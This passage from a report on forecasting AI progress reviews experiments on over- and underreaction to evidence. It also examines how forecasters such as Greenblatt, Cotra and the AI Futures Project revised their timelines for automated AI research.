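As with GDP, the forecaster should choose in advance which vintage will settle the forecast, because late reports will keep raising the total. A forecast over a shorter period is easier to check. At the end of November, for example, the forecaster can predict how many more reports about October will arrive during December. In the example with 40 incidents a month, about 12 should arrive. If 25 arrive, the forecaster learns within weeks that the estimate of either the delays or the number of incidents was wrong, and can correct it before using it to revise a forecast of risk.

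## Experiments and surveys on overreaction and underreaction

A forecaster who has corrected the incident counts for delay and exposure still has to decide how far to move the estimate. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with problems simple enough for Bayes' rule to give a known answer. Economists have compared professional forecasts with later outcomes. Their results seem to conflict. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that the experiments mostly find underreaction and the forecast surveys mostly find overreaction.

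### Bags of poker chips

An experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards uses two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, and the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. People asked for the chance that this is the mostly red bag typically say between 70% and 80%.

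The right answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so only the surplus of four red chips counts, and it multiplies the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip.

Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, concluded from many experiments that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to Bayes' rule, but not by enough. He called this *conservatism*. People need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

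*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments that varied the starting probabilities, the amount of data and how informative each draw was. Neither the starting probabilities nor the amount of data affected conservatism, but people were less conservative when each draw was less informative. Researchers took decades to follow up on that last result.

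### Strength and weight

Other experiments found that people draw overconfident conclusions from small samples. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin proposed that both results occur because people respond readily to the strength of evidence but not enough to its weight. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes strength, which is how extreme the evidence is, from weight, which is how reliable it is. A glowing reference from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight.

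Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate this with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, though nobody knows which side. People find 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60. But the first result has three more heads than tails, which justifies 93% confidence that the coin favours heads, while the second has four more, which justifies 97%, as in Edwards's example. Edwards's participants saw fairly large samples with unremarkable proportions, which is where Tversky and Griffin expect underreaction.

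They also looked for the pattern outside games of chance. They asked 111 students about 12 events due within two weeks, such as whether a football team would win or tie its next two games. The students were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted how they themselves would answer an opinion poll months later. This group was 81% confident and right 87% of the time. Tversky attributes the difference to people having a great deal of evidence about themselves and little about football teams. The results fit the theory, but they aren't a clean test of it because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

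### Weak and strong signals

Researchers had rarely tested how people respond to very weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) tested this with 500 people recruited online. A computer picked a green or a purple deck at random and showed one card from it. If 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck were spades, a spade favoured green by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each person played 12 rounds, and the ratios ranged from 1.02 to 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact mental arithmetic difficult.

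Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong cards. If $S$ is the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, they behaved on average as if it were

$$0.88 \times S^{0.76}.$$

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people acted on | Correct probability, starting from 50% | Probability implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 51% | 52% |
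| 1.2 | 1.27 | 55% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 78% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were. The errors on weak cards were small in percentage points, but they can add up for someone who sees weak evidence every week.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way to revise their beliefs but are unsure how far. They make a rough guess, then pull it towards a moderate-sized revision, which is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. The effect was smaller among people who had practised the task and those who did better on a short reasoning test, which supports this explanation.

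A second experiment, with 500 more people, used different starting probabilities and produced the same pattern. In the third, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of a calculator based on past games. Fans reacted to first-quarter shots about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have, and to fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds as strongly as they should have.

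The likelihood ratio at which overreaction turns into underreaction varied. It was about 1.8 in the first card experiment, 2.1 in the second, and 1.2 on the fitted curve for basketball. Nobody has measured it for AI evidence, so forecasters can't simply apply one of these curves in reverse to correct their own estimates.

People can also neglect several features of evidence at once. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, show that ignoring one feature can make people too sensitive to another, so that they overreact to both weak and strong evidence. For example, readers who notice the quality of a careful study of year-old AI models but forget its reference date might overreact to it, even though it is strong evidence about the older models. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, similarly predict overreaction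 in complex settings with noisy signals, and following AI news seems to fit that description well.

### Noticing that the world has changed

AI forecasters often have to judge whether the pace of progress has changed or one result was unusual. Massey and Wu studied a simple version of this problem with 40 people at the University of Chicago. Each sequence of ten draws began with an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the experimenters' program had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue urn. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

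Participants knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, which was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. A blue ball favoured the blue urn by a ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9, so there were 12 combinations. In the least stable setting with the most informative balls, a blue ball typically should have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. In the most stable setting with the least informative balls, it should have raised the estimate by about 6 points but raised it by 2.

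People underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that they generally see change where there is none. Massey and Wu's claim about differences between settings, which they call *system neglect*, is that people respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. Their fitted model implies that participants treated a 2% chance of a switch as 3.4% and a 20% chance as 10%, and treated a ratio of 1.5 as about 2.1 and a ratio of 9 as about 5.5. The figures for the ratios closely resemble the result of the card experiments, although the task was different.

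Participants improved during the first few sequences and very little after that. The screen always showed them the chance of a switch, which is information that people forecasting AI lack. Someone who misses a real acceleration in AI may have neglected the system or, like the simulated interest-rate forecasters, may have started with a reasonable but wrong belief about how often the pace changes.

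### Hearing the same thing twice

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice when several reports share a source. Participants had to estimate a number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent noisy estimate of it. Participants saw A's estimate directly, but the others reached them through intermediaries, each of which reported the average of A's estimate and one of the other three.

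In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Because they knew A's figure and how the intermediaries worked, they could recover the other three and average all four to get 7.75. Someone who averaged the four visible numbers would get 9.9. The true number was 10, so the wrong method gave the better answer in this round. Double counting makes estimates depend too heavily on whatever the shared source got right or wrong, so it doesn't push them in any fixed direction.

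Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap between reports) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping reports, compared with 0.05 among 47 who saw the independent estimates. Tripling the payments barely changed this result, and people did not improve over ten rounds. When the researchers fitted a model with two types of people, about 17% made almost no error and the other 83% averaged 0.79.

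Trading did not remove the error either. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann had participants trade an asset whose value was the unknown number. Prices were too high when the shared source was too optimistic and too low when it was too pessimistic. They also found the error when people estimated German economic growth from two newspaper articles that reported related forecasts. Simplifying the original task did help, and the median score for overlapping reports fell to zero. An AI forecaster might get a similar benefit from listing the original measurement behind each article before updating on any of them.

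People can make the opposite mistake with reports that are independent. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose an event has a 1% probability, and two independent signs are each 10 times as likely to appear if the event occurs as if it doesn't. The first sign raises the probability to 9%, and both together raise it to 50%. Someone who estimates 9% from each sign separately and averages the two estimates will stay at 9%. The estimated probability of a rare AI harm therefore depends heavily on whether two near misses came from separate investigations or from one.

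### Professional forecasters

Nobody knows the correct forecast of next year's inflation in the way that an experimenter knows the contents of an urn. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found a way to test forecasts without knowing it. They asked whether forecast revisions predict forecast errors:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast} = c + b\,(\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}) + \text{chance}.$$

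If forecasters use their information well, their revisions don't predict their later errors, and the slope $b$ is zero. A positive slope means that forecasters revised too little, since outcomes tend to go further in the direction of the revision. If the slope is negative, they revised too much, and outcomes tend to fall back toward the earlier forecast.

Suppose $c$ is zero and forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2.0% to 2.5%. If the slope $b$ is 1.2, inflation will average 2.5 + 1.2 × 0.5, or 3.1%. The forecasters should have moved by 1.1 points but moved by only 0.5, or 45% of the correct amount. If the slope is −0.4, inflation will average 2.3%, so they moved 1.7 times as far as they should have. In general, the forecast moves by $1/(1+b)$ of the correct amount.

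Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the average of professional forecasts of US inflation and found a slope of about 1.2. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2020) applied it to individual forecasters across a wider range of economic and financial variables. Average forecasts again tended to underreact, but individual forecasters typically overreacted.

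Both findings can be true because forecasters don't all have the same information. Suppose all forecasters start with the same prior for the true value, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each then sees a private signal whose error also has variance 1. The correct forecast is half of one's own signal. Suppose everyone overreacts and forecasts 70% of it instead.

Suppose a forecaster whose signal is 2 should forecast 1 but forecasts 1.4. The outcome will on average be 0.4 below that forecast, so this person's slope of error on revision is −0.4/1.4, or −0.29. Now suppose the true value is 1. The private errors cancel across many forecasters, so the average signal is also 1 and the average forecast is 0.7. The average forecast should have been higher, because the signals together carry far more information than any one of them. Its error is 0.3 after a revision of 0.7, so its slope is 0.3/0.7,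 or +0.43.

Individual overreactions can cancel out in the average forecast only if forecasters have private information. If every forecaster sees the same signal and gives it too much weight, the average overreacts as well. A published benchmark score is closer to a shared signal, whereas interviews with laboratory staff are closer to private ones. The median forecast in an AI survey could therefore overreact to public test results while underreacting to participants' private information.

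Negative individual slopes also need some caution. If a forecaster mistakenly types 2.7 instead of 2.5, the revision is 0.2 too high and the error is 0.2 too low. Such slips create a negative slope even when the forecaster's actual beliefs are correct.

Bastianello and Imas report more underreaction in forecasts of the near future and of persistent series, and more overreaction in forecasts of the distant future and of short-lived changes. This is close to the pattern in the card experiments, since today's news is usually more informative about next month than about a date years away.

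### Belief movement in markets

Augenblick and Rabin's rule that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty can be applied without a regression or a known correct answer. Augenblick and colleagues applied it to prices from about 260,000 sporting events on the Betfair betting exchange and to roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They converted the prices into probabilities and compared movement with the fall in uncertainty at different times before the outcome.

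In both markets, probabilities moved too much when the outcome was distant. Option prices moved back and forth for weeks while uncertainty hardly fell. In an option's last two weeks, movement was equal to or smaller than the fall in uncertainty, but there was still too much movement over the option's whole life.

Traders in these large markets have real money at stake, so the result can't be attributed to careless, unpaid students. But traders' attitudes to risk also affect prices, and other biases can make prices move too much. The card experiments are better evidence that people misjudge the strength of information, because the researchers knew the right answer. The market results make it more plausible that people also make this error outside the laboratory.

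### Do small updates make forecasters accurate?

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less accurate ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

This doesn't prove that making small updates improves accuracy. Forecasters who updated often also looked at more information. Those who made small updates owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, which left them less to correct. The best evidence that small updates help comes from the tournament's probability training, which improved accuracy. The size of updates statistically accounted for part of that improvement. But the researchers did not assign people to make small or large updates, so training may have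 improved some other skill that led to both smaller updates and greater accuracy.

Small updates aren't valuable in themselves. If a forecaster's estimate should rise from 20% to 43% after a laboratory's test score, moving only to 25% in order to look measured adds 0.18², or about 0.03, to the expected squared error until the next update.

He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a language model's current belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons further. A coherent reasoner's belief shouldn't predict this, but they found that the models' beliefs often did, in forecasting and in other open-ended tasks, with models moving further towards whatever they already favoured. Asking a model to think for longer about an AI risk estimate may therefore make the estimate more extreme without any new evidence.

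### Many benchmark results and a late report

None of these studies tested how people update on AI evidence. The predictions in the table are inferences from each study's design. They apply to someone who sees many weak benchmark results and a few strong reports that arrive late.

| Research | Many weak benchmark results | A few strong late reports |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism (Edwards) | Moves too little, but less so than for strong evidence | Moves much too little |
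| Strength and weight (Tversky) | Moves too much if a striking score comes from a small test | Moves too little if a thorough study finds a moderate effect |
| Weak and strong signals (Augenblick and colleagues) | Moves too much | Moves too little |
| System neglect (Massey and Wu) | Is relatively prone to false alarms while progress is steady | Is relatively slow to accept a change when changes are common |
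| Correlation neglect (Enke and Zimmermann) | Moves too much, because the tests overlap | Moves too much if several articles repeat the report |
| Error-on-revision test | Individuals, and perhaps the survey average, move too much | The average moves too little if the findings reach people separately |
| Movement in markets | Goes back and forth too much on distant questions | Moves too little on questions close to an answer |
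| Forecasting tournament | The best forecasters make many small updates | A large update is right if the report is strong enough |

The first and third rows conflict on weak evidence. The card experiments deserve more trust here because the older studies rarely used evidence that weak.

The curve from the first card experiment shows how these errors might combine. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and sees ten independent benchmark results, each favouring the hypothesis by a ratio of 1.1. The estimate should rise to 39%, but someone who follows the curve will reach 52%. If a late report then counts against the hypothesis by a ratio of 10, the estimate should fall to 6%, but this person's will fall only to 17%, almost three times the correct figure.

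If the late report had supported the hypothesis, the correct estimate would have been 87% and this person would have reached 85%. The two errors nearly cancel when slow evidence confirms fast evidence, but add up when the two conflict. A forecaster can therefore look well calibrated while late reports keep agreeing with the benchmarks, then be badly wrong the first time one disagrees.

The overshoot may be smaller for someone who reads all ten scores in one table. In the card experiments, people reacted less to several cards together than to a single card of the same total strength. The forecaster can reduce both errors by writing down a likelihood ratio for each result before choosing a new probability. A ratio of 1.1 moves an estimate of 20% to just under 22%, and having that ratio written down makes it harder to justify a jump to 30% on the day of a model release.

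## How AI forecasters have revised their estimates

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe in the 2030s. But forecasters have also made many short-range predictions about AI, and enough of these have resolved to compare with the outcomes. Several forecasters have published their reasons for revising their estimates, so outsiders can judge whether the evidence justified the revisions.

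### Predictions for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
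| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55%, later updated to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

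The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and least accurate on Cybench. The Cybench error arose partly because many respondents mistakenly thought companies would prefer not to publish a high score, since it would suggest that a model could carry out real attacks.

One outcome, the OSWorld score, changed after the forecasts were scored. Epoch AI first recorded it as 66.3%, which made the median forecast look 6 points too low. The later figure was 72.6%, so the forecast was almost 13 points too low.

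The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose as described. The average squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, because there were only three questions and one company decided all the answers.

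The third rating is the most informative about risk. Many respondents doubted that models could invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving people with basic training meaningful help with known threats, which respondents didn't expect. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study found that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) and biology experts had similarly underestimated, by a wide margin, how much AI would help.

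Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even so, the respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Those who expected the machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

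### Out-of-date starting points

Some of the revenue error may come from the \$4.7 billion baseline that the survey gave respondents. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the correct baseline was about \$6.4 billion.

The median forecast of \$16 billion is 3.4 times the baseline. If respondents thought the baseline described December, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in one year. The same growth from the correct baseline of \$6.4 billion gives \$21.8 billion, which removes about 40% of the error in dollars. But if they knew the figure dated from August, they expected 3.4-fold growth over 16 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate gives \$16 billion when applied to the December figure, so a more recent baseline would not have changed the forecast.

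Epoch AI suspects that some respondents anchored on the old figure. But many who explained their forecasts expected two- to threefold annual growth, which gives at most \$19.2 billion even from the correct baseline. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

An old baseline also lowered some of the SWE-bench forecasts, but there it offset part of the error. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, and AI Digest did not update its reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened. Some early respondents reasoned from 55%, which should have made their forecasts too low. The median was still 7 points too high, and would probably have been even higher without the old baseline.

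A forecaster can avoid this problem by moving the baseline to the present before extrapolating, and by recording that adjustment separately from the expected growth. If the forecast fails, the forecaster can then check whether the adjustment or the growth estimate was wrong.

### Experts and superforecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when a company leader predicted something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good estimate.

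Much of the comparison comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
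| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters \$90 billion | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents correctly predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Most LEAP forecasters predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026, even though they answered later. The measured accuracy of forecasters therefore depends heavily on who volunteered.

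Todd's timing exaggerates the pattern a little. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could have proved too low but not yet too high, because two months of progress remained. Todd thinks one of his own forecasts, \$225 billion of revenue for the leading companies, may be too high. The timing can't explain the largest misses, though, since AI passed the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts long before their deadlines.

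The misses also share a cause. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. That was reasonable while both trends were plausible, but the faster one continued, so nearly every forecast based on the compromise was too low. A dozen errors with the same cause are much weaker evidence of bad judgement than a dozen independent errors.

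In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd notes, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey paper on AI Impacts' website has an upload date of September 2026, so anyone who first read the 2054 estimate there saw it when it already looked decades too late. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

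Forecasters were better at predicting what didn't change. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. A good record on benchmarks is therefore a much better reason to trust someone's estimate of when a dangerous capability will arrive than their estimate of how governments and companies will respond.

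### Greenblatt and Cotra

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes how, in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt became less confident in very fast progress. At the start of that year, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

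Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, might produce models with a time horizon of eight hours by then. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without a jump of that size. Greenblatt then worked through what full automation by 2029 would require:

1. AI would probably have to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028. The time horizon would need to double every 96 days, while Greenblatt expected about 170. Greenblatt gave this roughly a 25% chance.
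2. AI would then have to automate research engineering, which would probably take more than another year.
3. It would finally have to automate the rest of AI research, which might take between three months and a year and a half.

The change from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, so Greenblatt in effect treated the evidence of 2025 as about half as likely in a world where automation arrives by 2029 as in one where it doesn't. Greenblatt also argued, in favor of the later date, that another year of steady growth made it safer to assume that growth would continue. This may be one reason the estimate for 2033 fell by only five points.

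A reader asked whether Greenblatt had overreacted to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. The objection would be decisive if GPT-5 had been the only evidence, but Greenblatt also relied on the growth in time horizons throughout 2025 and on several other large training runs.

Later measurements exceeded Greenblatt's forecast. Greenblatt expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the start of 2028. At 170 days per doubling, that implies a horizon of about 4.7 hours in February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released that month, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its test tasks in the meantime. By August 2026, Greenblatt privately estimated that AI was speeding up research work at AI companies by 1.7 times. That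 figure measures AI's present usefulness and doesn't show how far the 15% has moved.

Opus 4.6 also led Cotra to abandon a January forecast after only seven weeks. That forecast gave a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The revision relied on an extremely noisy estimate of 12 hours in February. If that horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach almost 70 hours by the end of December. Starting from the bottom of METR's range, it would still reach about 30 hours, so Cotra could reasonably call the January median too low without trusting the 12-hour figure.

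### The AI Futures Project from 2025 to August 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that follows, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year. His median was later because the possible dates extend much further into the future than into the past. Other members of the team had still later medians, but many readers took the title as the group's forecast.

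The table shows how the two longest-serving forecasters' medians changed.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
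| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman coder was a slightly more demanding milestone. In December 2025, Lifland moved his date two years later even though the milestone had become easier, so his date for the same milestone would have moved by more than two years.

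The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of that change in April and listed the reasons. Some were new data, including results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Another was METR's new version of its time-horizon tests, which revised old data and made past growth look faster. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

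Kokotajlo also changed his view of what the milestone requires. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. At a steady doubling time of four months, the change alone brings the date forward by 4 × log₂3, or about six months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so up to a third of the change may reflect a new judgement about how hard the goal is. (The group's model allows growth to speed up, which would make the true share smaller.)

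By August the group no longer relied on time horizons alone, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two further methods, based on revenue and on programmers' uplift. The second assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now $U_0$, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U_1$, and the doubling time is $d$ months, then

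$$\text{months remaining} = d \log_2 \frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂19, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The estimate depends heavily on the current uplift, for which the evidence is known to be poor. The wait would be 13 months with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April, and 44 months with 1.04, the lowest result from METR's trial of developers.

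All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs without first working out the dates they would give. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and those inputs describe the same companies and models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters.

The group also clarified in August that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible. Some members had already been assuming this, but the written explanation had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Someone who had been allowing for government intervention could have moved to an earlier date just by adopting the new definition.

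The group has also checked its scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. With more data, their estimate was about 75% by July, and in August it was 70% to 90%. These averages combine very different results. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmarks and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. One of the scenario's authors replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. The low uplift figure was more relevant than the average for someone who wants to know how soon AI will automate research.

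### Keeping only the simulations that fit

In its November report, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's pace 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) improves. For the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues used the same ranges of values but kept only the simulations in which the AI speed-up matched METR's figure. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher, defined as one that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, is February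 2027.

The result depends on what else a simulation has to match. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than the growth in most of the surviving simulations.

They compared the filtered model with simpler methods. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, without further acceleration, the milestone arrives in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of uplift gives mid-2028. They all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

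Filtering is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule. Each simulation represents a possible world, and discarding those that contradict the evidence leaves the right mixture of those that remain. But this works only if the evidence is certain, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible. A simulation with a smaller speed-up should therefore lose weight without disappearing. If $s_i$ is the speed-up in simulation $i$, the correct weight is

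$$w_i \propto P(\text{METR's report} \mid s_i).$$

An invented example shows how much this could matter.

| AI speed-up in the simulation | Share of simulations | Superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 | Weight with strict filtering | Weight allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 36% | 30% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.7 | 4% | 80% | 1 | 1 |

Before the report, the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 is 20%. Strict filtering raises it to 80%, but allowing for error raises it to only 40%, because the slower simulations were so much more common at the start that many remain. Lifland and colleagues' final forecasts also draw on the simpler methods, so they don't depend entirely on the filter.

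### Was the model wrong?

If a model gave a speed-up less than a 4% chance and the speed-up happened, the model becomes less credible. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that the model was basically sound and 20% sure that a rival was better. If the model gave the speed-up a 4% chance and the rival gave it 20%, the model's credibility falls to (0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 44%. Keeping only the simulations that match what happened can't reveal this, because even a badly wrong model usually has a few runs that fit.

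The surviving runs may also fit for the wrong reasons. In these runs, AI is already very good at research, and further gains come quickly. In a better model, the same speed-up might have a temporary cause, and later progress might be much slower. The old model might also have underestimated AI at every stage, in which case even the filtered dates could be too late. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

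The main published criticism of the update concerns what caused the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will naturally give them more computing power, and expects this to explain about as much of the speed-up as AI's help does.

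In one of Greenblatt's models, experimental computing power growing at twice its usual rate would speed up overall progress by 1.24 times. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and experimental computing power would have to grow even faster for Tadepalli's "about as much" to hold. If the total is only 1.4, the figure METR got when it included other companies' models, the growth in experiments could explain more than half of it. The objection therefore depends on the total speed-up, which METR's evidence doesn't settle.

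Tadepalli also doubts the reports of very high uplift, because if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers an uplift of only 1.3 times and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. These figures probably understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and they describe OpenAI rather than Anthropic. But they come from a more concrete question than "how many times faster are you?", and they are far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

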